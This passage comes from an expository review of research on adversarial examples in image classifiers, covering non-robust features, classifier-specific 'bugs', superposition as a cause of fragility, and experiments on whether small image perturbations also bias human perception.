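In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with random target classes on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained only on the altered images did better than guessing on all five. They scored 59.2% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, they scored 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers didn't report the control with fixed target classes, so some of this accuracy could come from leakage.

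They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which should rely less on non-robust features. They tested both kinds of network on clean pictures and on pictures with blur, noise, altered contrast and other corruptions. The table gives the results for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a collection of retinal scans.

| Test pictures | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
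|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 10 to 12 percentage points and raised it on corrupted images by more than that. It helped with corrupted images in every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Mouton and colleagues attribute the pattern to non-robust features, which raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it after a distribution shift. If they are right, weak cues contribute to both adversarial fragility and one kind of failure on new data.

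But blur and noise resemble an attack more than most distribution shifts do, because they also disturb fine detail. The researchers note that they did not test on images from independent sources, such as another hospital.

### Patterns that depend on the kind of training

Two groups have questioned what the networks in the relabelling experiment learned. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of training. They made one set of CIFAR-10 pictures that kept the features of an adversarially trained network and another that kept the features of an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways:

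- supervised learning, in which the network learns to predict the labels,
- contrastive learning, in which it learns to match altered versions of the same picture,
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in missing patches, and
- diffusion, in which it removes noise from pictures.

To measure what each network had learned, they trained a simple linear classifier on its internal numbers and divided the classifier's accuracy by that of the same method on ordinary pictures. A score of 1 would mean the restricted pictures were as good as the originals. In the worst of the four kinds of training, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features only 0.307. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs when both had learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they had the same design.

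The team concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. This weakens the idea that they are simply part of the data and that any network could find them. It doesn't refute the relabelling result, though, because a faint pattern may predict labels in new photographs without helping to fill in a missing patch. Requiring a feature to help with every task is a stricter test than requiring it to predict the label.

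### Fragments of larger patterns

Non-robust features might also be less strange than the noise-like alterations suggest. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small fragments of things people recognise, such as part of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A fragment of whisker can be a good sign of a cat, but a small change to the image could erase it or add it to a picture of a dog.

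The team trained networks on relabelled pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that only non-robust features could help predict the labels. They then tested these networks on pictures they had made using an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

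Networks trained with random target classes scored 21% to 23% on such pictures from CIFAR-10 and 24% to 31% on those from a nine-class version of ImageNet. Fixed target classes served as a control, because anything the networks learned from the visible object should then push accuracy below chance. Networks trained this way scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, but 22% to 24% on the nine-class ImageNet, where guessing would score about 11%.

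Springer and colleagues conclude that at least some non-robust features share patterns with robust ones. Their results don't show how much of a network's fragility comes from these features. Their networks also learned less from relabelled pictures than those in the original experiment. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, they scored 46.8% with random target classes and 21.9% with fixed ones, compared with 63.3% and 43.7% in the original. Both experiments found an effect in the same direction, but its size evidently depends on details of the method.

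### Real patterns or artefacts

A cue may predict the right answer without being a property of the objects themselves. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether non-robust features are real patterns that only an "alien" kind of perception could detect, or artefacts of deep learning. An artefact is a regular pattern that comes from how an instrument records or processes the world. Lens flare, one of his examples, can help someone work out where the sun was when a photograph was taken, even though the bright disc in the image was not in the scene.

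Accuracy on new photographs cannot settle the question, because artefacts can predict well too. Buckner compares this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about scientific reasoning. Every emerald examined so far supports both the rule that emeralds are green and the rule that they are "grue", which means green before some future date and blue afterwards. Goodman asked what justifies expecting the next emerald to be green.

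The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evolution has shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors make good predictions. Networks have no such history, so they can learn predictors that no person would consider. As Buckner notes, Quine's argument gives people some reason to trust the properties they notice, but it doesn't show that the properties they don't notice are useless.

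The later experiments give some support to both possibilities. A pattern that appears under one kind of training and mostly disappears under another behaves somewhat like lens flare, which depends on the lens. If the pattern is a fragment of a whisker, however, it is a real part of the animal that people could in principle see. Networks may well use both kinds of features.

Buckner thinks the answer matters most where networks predict better than people can, such as in protein folding. If a network succeeds there by using real patterns that people cannot perceive, removing those patterns to make it more robust or easier to understand would discard knowledge. If the patterns are artefacts, scientists who build theories on them could mistake effects of their own instrument for facts about nature.

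## Can a small perturbation work without using any real cue?

The few-cues and weak-cues explanations differ on how many cues a network uses, but in both, an attack works by changing cues the network learned from its data. In other explanations, the cause lies in the network itself, which may have irregularities that correspond to nothing in the data, or may store its cues so close together that changing one disturbs the others.

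### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment showed that adversarial changes can contain real evidence of the target class. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that contain no such evidence but still fool a network. Nakkiran calls them bugs, meaning faults in a particular classifier rather than properties of the data.

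The construction needs several networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The attacker picks one to fool and alters a picture of a dog to meet two conditions:

- The chosen network should answer "cat".
- The other networks, on average, should still answer "dog".

The attacker changes the image x to minimise L(f(x), cat) + L(g(x), dog), where f is the chosen network, g is the average of the others, and L is the error against the given label. If all the networks learned the same cues for cats, adding those cues would make the others output "cat" too, which would increase the second term.

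*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with both ordinary adversarial examples and Nakkiran's kind. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on unaltered photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

| Training pictures | Random target class | Fixed target class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Examples built to fool only one network | 11.3% | 7.8% |

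New networks trained on the examples that fooled only one network learned almost nothing about the target class. With a fixed target, a score below 10% is unsurprising, because anything a network learns from the visible animals lowers its score.

### How often attacks find bugs

Nakkiran searched for bugs on purpose, so the construction doesn't show how often an ordinary attack finds them. The 2026 paper measures this with four extra networks of the same design as the attacked one. It compares their average output for the original picture with their average output for the altered one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It then divides the result by the typical distance between their outputs for ordinary pictures of the two classes. If the outputs for ordinary dogs and cats are typically 0.8 apart and the alteration moves the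 average output by 0.04, the score is 0.05. A score near 0 indicates a bug, while a score of 1 means the alteration changed the extra networks' output as much as swapping a dog for a cat typically would.

The table shows results for two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The budgets are measured in the L-infinity norm, and "bugs" are successful attacks that scored below 0.1.

| Budget | Ordinary network: robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks |
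|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Bugs made up most of the successful attacks on the ordinary network at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255. The share counted as bugs depends heavily on the cut-off, since only 23.1% of the attacks at 1/255 scored below 0.01. According to the paper, the two kinds of example probably lie on a continuum.

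At 5/255, bugs make up a larger share of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, but few attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded. Allowing for each network's accuracy on clean pictures, bugs fooled the ordinary network on roughly 14% of all test pictures and the adversarially trained one on about 4%.

Bugs still exist at larger budgets, even though the shares fall, because any change that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255. The attack takes 100 steps to make the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer, so with a larger budget it probably finds changes that fool every network instead of bugs. When the team deliberately searched for bugs, they got the chosen wrong answer on 98.1% of test pictures.

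Bugs are also easy to undo. The researchers applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to both bugs and ordinary adversarial examples. The ordinary examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while bugs kept theirs only 3.9% of the time and went back to the original label 85.7% of the time. A cue the network had learned in training should mostly have survived, because the training pictures had gone through the same changes.

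Developers can reduce bugs without making the cues more robust. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its error low even when its weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average L2 change needed to alter the networks' shared cues stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. Sharpness-aware minimisation raised robust accuracy at 3/255 only from 3.7% to 7.5%, so an ordinary network with fewer bugs is still easy to fool.

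All of these figures rely on transfer to other networks as a stand-in for the use of real cues, so a real cue that only one network had learned would count as a bug. This could happen, since Carter and colleagues found that networks of the same design often could not classify one another's pixel subsets. The relabelling results are evidence against this for the examples that the team built to fool one network, but the team did not repeat the test on the low-scoring examples from ordinary attacks. An example could also fool several networks because they all store their cues in the same awkward way, and it would then wrongly count as using a real cue.

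### Three features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network produces a fixed number of internal values, called its dimensions. A layer can store each feature as a direction in the space of those values. If all the directions are at right angles, the layer can hold only as many features as it has dimensions. In superposition, a network stores more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap. This can work well because any one picture contains only a few of the features.

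Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features, A, B and C, in directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To store a picture, the network multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's strength and adds the results. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored point by the feature's direction, number by number, and adds the products. If A has strength 1 and the others are absent, the stored point is (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, the reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for C is also −0.5. So raising A by 1 lowers the readings for B and C by 0.5 each, even though the strengths of those features have not changed.

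This does no harm while A is the only feature present, because the network can set negative readings to 0. But an attacker can cause an error by adding features in combinations that ordinary pictures rarely contain. Suppose the network detects A whenever the reading for A is above 0.5, and a picture contains only A, at strength 0.6. The attacker adds 0.2 of B and 0.2 of C. The reading for A falls to 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the network no longer detects A, although A is as strong as before. With three dimensions and no overlap, the reading would have stayed at 0.6.

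The effect grows with the number of overlapping features. If 100 other features each overlap with A by 0.1, changing each of them by 0.05 in the right direction moves the reading for A by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as for a weighted sum of pixels, but the 100 features need not be evidence for or against the answer. A network could therefore base its decision on one excellent cue and still be fragile because other stored features overlap with that cue.

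If an attacker can also change A, the most efficient way to lower A's reading for a given L2 length is to lower A by 1 for every 0.5 added to B and to C. An attack on overlapping features will therefore often change a real cue as well. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, similarly suggest that the alterations in the relabelling experiment contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, and that new networks can learn something from these combinations.

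### Toy networks with a controlled amount of overlap

Elhage and colleagues (2022) had already linked superposition to adversarial examples in small artificial networks, and Gorton and Lewis extended that work. Their networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features a network packed into each dimension. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

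Adversarial training also reduced the number of features per dimension, so the influence ran in both directions. Gorton and Lewis compared one pair of networks in detail and found about twice as much overlap in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some adversarially trained networks resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so they conjectured that the arrangement of the features also matters.

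Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classification task in which they could calculate the right answer after any attack. Each class has its own input values, and the right answer is the class whose values have the largest total. The network must pass all the input values through a layer with few dimensions.

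The table gives the network's robust accuracy.

| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes make the task harder in any case, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. Ten classes in five dimensions held up better than four classes in two. When the layer had one dimension for every class, 1,000 attempted attacks never changed the network's answer without also changing the right one. (Robust accuracy still falls short of 100% there, partly because it includes mistakes the network makes without any attack.)

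Overlap doesn't always cause mistakes. With A, B and C at 120 degrees, each reading equals 1.5 times the feature's strength minus half the total strength of all three. The strongest feature therefore always has the highest reading, and a network that picks the highest reading is always right. With more than three features in two dimensions, some pairs must overlap more than others, so the strongest feature may not have the highest reading.

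Stevinson and colleagues derive the most efficient attack for their toy network. To move an input from class j to class k, the attacker should change each input value i in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ),

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that value, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which it reads the two classes. An input value that belongs to neither class still changes if its direction points partly towards k or away from j. Real attacks matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. The match is less impressive than it sounds. In a linear network, the gradient that the attack follows is given by nearly the same formula, whether or not the features overlap.

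### Why an attack on one network fools another

Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks transfer when two networks arrange their features alike. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the features overlap in the same way, so the best attack is the same for both. They tested this by changing which features occurred together in the training data, then training toy networks from different random starts. When features occurred independently, the networks arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbours often occurred together, the networks arranged them almost identically and 98% of attacks transferred.

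The weak-cues explanation would not predict this range. If transfer depended only on which cues predict the label, the networks' attacks should have transferred about equally well, because all the networks performed the same task with the same evidence for each class.

The result also makes the 2026 classification harder to interpret, because its measure would classify two sets of attacks differently even though both exploit overlap in the same way. It would count most attacks on the networks with independent features as bugs, since they don't transfer, and nearly all attacks on the networks with the ring as uses of real cues.

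Gorton and Lewis say superposition could also explain transfer, and they note that networks share representations, but their experiments don't test this explanation. The evidence on transfer is less direct for image networks than for the toy task. Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different random starts developed similar patterns of overlap between classes, such as "cat" being closer to "dog". But when the classifiers started from a network already trained on millions of other images, the order of the classes varied at random from run to run. If a shared arrangement explains transfer, attacks that exploit this overlap should transfer less well between these pretrained classifiers.

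### Superposition in image networks

Nobody can list all the features in a real image network, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis did this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a layer's internal values from a few entries in a long list of learned directions. They used versions of ResNet18 that others had trained on ImageNet to withstand attacks of different sizes. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could rebuild its internal values from the same number of entries. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But the internal values of more robust networks might also be easier to rebuild because they are less noisy.

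In another test, adversarial pictures activated more entries than clean ones. In the network's last layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351. A simpler, one-step attack raised it only to 128, so not every attack has this effect there. Gorton and Lewis also could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness would change too, as they had done in the toy networks.

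Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap between classes in a vision transformer by inserting a narrow layer just before the output, so that all the classes had to share a few dimensions. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The researchers used the overlaps between classes to predict such side effects on the classes not involved in the attack. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

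Some of that correlation follows from the design. With two dimensions, all ten class scores depend on the same two internal numbers, so almost any change that moves a truck towards "car" has to move the other eight scores in much the same way. But the effect also appeared without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, led the network to rely on fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

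A less favourable result appears in their supplement, where widening the layer from two dimensions to ten greatly reduced the overlap between classes but hardly changed robust accuracy.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the networks are not fragile simply because a narrow layer limits what they can learn. But the attack fooled the widest network on about 85% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 80% for the narrowest, which also suggests that overlap in this layer is not the main reason for the fragility. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and they say other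 weaknesses may matter more in some networks.

### More features and more robustness

If superposition makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on small image networks and found that it often fails.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring the error. If pᵢ is feature i's share of all the activity in the autoencoder, the number of effective features is

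F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

F is 4 when four features are equally active, but about 1.2 when one has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer measures superposition, and a value above 1 means the features have to share dimensions.

After adversarial training, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original level when networks had to distinguish only two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. Networks with a single layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold.

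Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads a network with spare capacity to add defensive features, but forces a network without it to use fewer features. Some results don't fit this pattern neatly. With three classes, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it, and the researchers can't explain why.

These findings refute the claim that robustness always requires fewer features, but not the claim that overlap can make a network fragile, because the number of features can increase without more overlap. A layer with 512 neurons, for example, could go from 100 effective features to 200 and still represent them all at right angles to each other. Bereska and colleagues report the changes relative to each network's starting level, so a doubling doesn't by itself show that features began to share dimensions. The increases were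 also largest in wide networks with simple tasks, where spare room is most likely. Even in a crowded layer, the features that determine the answer could stay separate while the others overlap.

The results may also be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose robust versions of ResNet18 seemed to have less superposition. Those networks had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which should leave little spare capacity. But both studies depend on autoencoders, whose results vary with their settings, and the two measures may disagree even on the same network.

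### Predictions that don't depend on cues

If fragility depends only on cues, two networks that use the same cues should be about equally easy to fool, and retraining a network on the same data should not help much. If it comes from bugs, a retrained network should have new bugs in different places, so pictures that exploited the old ones should stop working. Averaging the answers of several retrained networks should also protect against attacks that exploit bugs, but not against attacks on cues that all the networks share.

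If superposition makes networks fragile, then giving a network more dimensions can make it more robust even if its data and cues stay the same. Attacks should also change features unrelated to either class, in a pattern that researchers can calculate from the network's weights. Both predictions hold in toy networks. In image networks there is some evidence for the pattern, but widening the last layer did not produce the expected gain in robustness. Bereska and colleagues propose testing this more directly by designing networks to limit superposition and measuring whether they become harder to fool.

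## Are people fooled by the same small changes?

The few-cues account takes for granted that the small changes that fool networks don't fool people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, noted that nobody had investigated this thoroughly, and ran the first large test. Other teams followed, and their results seem to conflict, partly because "fooled" can mean three different things:

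- **A biased choice.** Someone who must pick between given options picks the attacker's option more often than they otherwise would.
- **A changed identification.** Someone names the attacker's class even though the original class is also among the options.
- **A confident error.** Someone has time to look, gives the wrong answer and is sure of it.

A network under attack often shows all three at once, while a person might show only the first. For example, someone who has to say which of two nearly identical pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat can lean towards one and still know that both show an omelette.

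### A glimpse of a cat

The usual attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's error, which nobody can compute for a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues tested whether attacks made for networks would transfer to people. They gave some of their ten networks an extra layer that blurs a picture more strongly away from the centre, as the eye does, and then attacked all ten at once. They kept only altered pictures that fooled most of the networks (all ten in one part, at least seven in another), which should have excluded most pictures that relied on flaws peculiar to one network, such as Nakkiran's bugs. The attack could change each colour value by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, enough for people to notice on a screen.

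The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by flashes of random noise that cut short further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

In one condition, neither answer was right. For example, participants saw an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". The limit on the alteration was slightly higher in this condition, at 40. For all three pairs of classes, participants chose the class the image had been altered towards more than half the time. This is good evidence that the attack biased their choice, because merely spoiling the picture would not have favoured either answer.

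In the other conditions, participants could choose the right answer. As a control, the team added the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its size and general appearance but breaks its alignment with the picture. The table shows how many participants did worse on the attacked pictures.

| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with the perturbation upside down |
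|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The effect was small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what is probably the same experiment, since the participant numbers match in every group. They report 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with the upside-down control. The attacked pictures fooled two networks between 57% and 89% of the time, though neither network had been used to make them.

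With longer viewing, the true class was obvious in most of the pictures, although one cat altered to look like a dog remained convincing as a dog. The published version narrowed its title accordingly, to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave people unlimited time to choose between cat and dog. People still made more errors on the attacked pictures (13.5%) than on the controls (8.9%). The team acknowledges that a perturbation of this size may simply have covered parts of the animal that people needed to see.

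### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, instead tested whether people could guess how a network had labelled pictures that fooled it. They recruited 1,800 people online and asked for these guesses in most of their eight experiments. The pictures stayed on the screen until people responded. Many were "fooling images", meaningless patterns or coloured static that a network labels as a familiar object. Others were handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

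Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants matched the network more often than chance, and the figures were high. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed their data to calculate how often the average participant matched the network.

| Pictures and options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
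| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the network's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
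| Objects with a misleading texture, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures can differ greatly. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who guesses at random will match the network on one picture on average. Zhou and Firestone counted people as agreeing with the network if they matched it at least twice, and added half of those who matched it exactly once. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the pictures.

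Average agreement of 10% is still five times chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that a few easy pictures and some educated guessing explained most of it. One pattern that the network called a chain-link fence simply looked like one. They ran five experiments of their own:

1. They gave 200 people ten of the patterns with four labels each. With three random labels as alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. With alternatives that shared a visible feature with the picture, this fell to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. A glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano", for example, could also be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp.
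2. For the same ten classes, they compared the pattern that people in an earlier test had judged most like the class with the one judged least like it. Two groups of 100 people agreed with the network well above chance on the first kind and below chance on the second.
3. They showed 200 people patterns made for different networks, with ten possible labels. Agreement was 26% for networks trained on ImageNet, but close to the chance level of 10% for networks trained on handwritten digits.
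4. They made new static images and asked people which of three best matched a class. Agreement was at chance, and no single image did significantly better.
5. They chose 20 patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks. With similar-looking alternatives, people's agreement was slightly below chance, even though any two networks agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

Some of these controls make people likely to disagree with the network. The researchers chose the similar-looking labels by eye to fit the picture, and people had already found the patterns in the second experiment to be poor examples of their class. It is still reasonable to require people to reject the alternative labels, because a network picks its label with great confidence from 1,000 options that include them. The fourth experiment is the most convincing because it doesn't rely on hand-picked labels or on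 selecting the patterns people find least recognisable.

Even if people had always agreed with the network, that would not have meant that these images fooled them. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking as if it is that thing. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one. An image classifier can't make this distinction because it has to choose a label. Most of the pictures were also nothing like ordinary photographs with faint alterations, and Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could guess the network's answer for photographs altered in that way.

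### Two nearly identical omelettes

To test faint alterations directly, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given class. Since both pictures showed the same object, recognising it didn't help participants choose. The alterations changed each colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255.

In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of pictures that both showed, for example, a cat. The researchers had altered one picture to make networks more confident that it was a cat and the other to make them less confident. In a second experiment, 396 people saw two versions of a photograph of something other than a cat. The researchers had altered one version towards "cat" and given the other the same alteration flipped from left to right. In a third, another 389 people saw two versions of a photograph,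 one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They chose the more cat-like picture in some blocks and the more truck-like one in others.

In all three experiments, people chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the change. In the first experiment, people might have chosen the sharper picture. In the second, they might have chosen the more visibly distorted one, although a separate check gave no sign of this. Neither explanation works for the third, because people's choices between the same two pictures depended on which class they were looking for.

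The bias was detectable even when no value changed by more than 2. At that size, people in the third experiment chose the picture favoured by the attack on 52% of trials, and a network that had not helped to make the pictures chose it on 85.3%. If both had followed the attack on some trials and guessed on the rest, people would have followed it on 4% of trials and the network on 71%.

This is only a biased choice. When people had to classify a single altered picture, they made relatively few mistakes, even with changes of up to 16. The small bias is still evidence about the cause of adversarial examples, because an irregularity in one network's weights should not affect a person's judgement. At least part of what these attacks change must be a cue that people can use too. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that both people and networks are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural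 images.

Edges may be one such cue. In another experiment, 396 people compared images altered using a convolutional network with images altered using a transformer, with changes of up to 16. They mostly judged the transformer's version more like the target class. The transformer's alterations followed edges more closely, and people tended to choose the version with more edges, though this correlation was weak (0.16). The transformer also classified pictures with conflicting shape and texture by shape slightly more often than the convolutional network did.

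### A dog that people report as a frog

Image changes had larger effects on people when researchers generated them with adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered pictures using four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds with no noise afterwards, and gave them unlimited time to choose among nine kinds of animal.

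The largest changes in the main comparisons had an L2 size of 30. The most effective changes came from a network trained to withstand changes of size 3. They stopped people from reporting the original animal about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people reported that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in a photograph of the target animal had almost none either. The results hardly changed when the team varied the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

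This is a large change in identification. The change to the picture is also larger than it may sound. Each picture has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so an L2 size of 30 spread evenly would alter each value by about 0.077 (30 / √150,528), or 20 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If the attack altered only a square of 100 by 100 pixels, it could change every value there by 17% of the full range, enough to sketch a face. For comparison, Gaziv and colleagues give the typical distance between two unrelated photographs as 130.

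The size of the change doesn't explain everything, though. Changing every value by 16 steps in a picture of this resolution would give an L2 size of 24, not far below 30. Yet people made few errors on single pictures with changes of up to 16 in the experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues. The ordinary network's alterations also failed at size 30, so which change the attacker makes matters more than its size.

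It is less clear whether people were wrong about these pictures. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error if it differs from the original photograph's label. But if an attack gives a dog the features of a frog and most people then report a frog, the altered picture may have become a picture of a frog. Elsayed and colleagues could avoid this problem because people with unlimited time still saw the original object, so hurried answers that differed could be called mistakes. They point out that fooling people without a time limit would require another standard for what counts as a mistake. They also reject any definition of an adversarial example that requires a person to keep the original label, because such an example could never fool a person.

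### Changed answers and confidence

These experiments recorded which answer people chose but not how sure they were, so none of them shows that people make the kind of confident error networks make. The 60% figure from Gaziv and colleagues, for example, could mean that 60% of viewers were certain they had seen the target animal, or that everyone was undecided and picked it 60% of the time.

Elsayed and colleagues recorded how quickly people answered, which gives an indirect clue to how confident they were. When neither answer was right, the attack influenced people's fastest responses but had no detectable effect on their slowest ones. The researchers think the attack may have made people more confident in these cases. When one answer was right, people tended to respond more slowly to attacked pictures than to the others, though only two of the comparisons were statistically significant.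 This suggests that people hesitated, perhaps because the attacker's cues competed with those of the original object.

A later experiment also points to hesitation. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to create pictures that lie on the boundary between two classes, such as a bird and a monkey. People took longer to answer when their answers were more divided. Because the pictures were designed to be ambiguous, the experiment can't show whether a different kind of attack could make someone quickly and confidently wrong.

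Optical illusions show that people can be confidently wrong about what they see. But illusions generally don't resemble small changes to photographs, as Elsayed and colleagues note. To show that a small change can make people confidently wrong, researchers would have to give them unlimited time and a free choice of answer, ask how sure they were, and establish what the changed picture still showed without relying on human judgement.

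These effects have appeared at very different sizes of change. Changes of 2 steps out of 255 bias people's choices when they have unlimited time to look. Changes of 32 steps alter what people identify in a small share of brief glimpses, and changes with an L2 size of 30 do so in most viewings when the attack comes from an adversarially trained network. Ordinary networks, by contrast, changed their answers on most pictures at about 3 steps in the CIFAR-10 tests.

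### Attacks without a gradient

The comparison between people and networks is still uneven. An attacker who can inspect a network can compute the gradient for every pixel in one pass, and can repeat this hundreds of times. To get the same information from a person, an experimenter would have to change one pixel value at a time and see whether the person's answers change. At one answer per second, testing all 150,528 values once would take about 42 hours, and this would cover only a single step of the attack.

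One answer per value would also be far too few to detect the effect of a slight change on how often a person says "cat". Even after 10,000 showings of a picture that someone calls a cat half the time, the measured rate has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, and the effect of changing one value slightly would almost certainly be much smaller. Experimenters could save time by varying many values at once, but people's answers would still be noisy, and people get tired and remember what they have seen.

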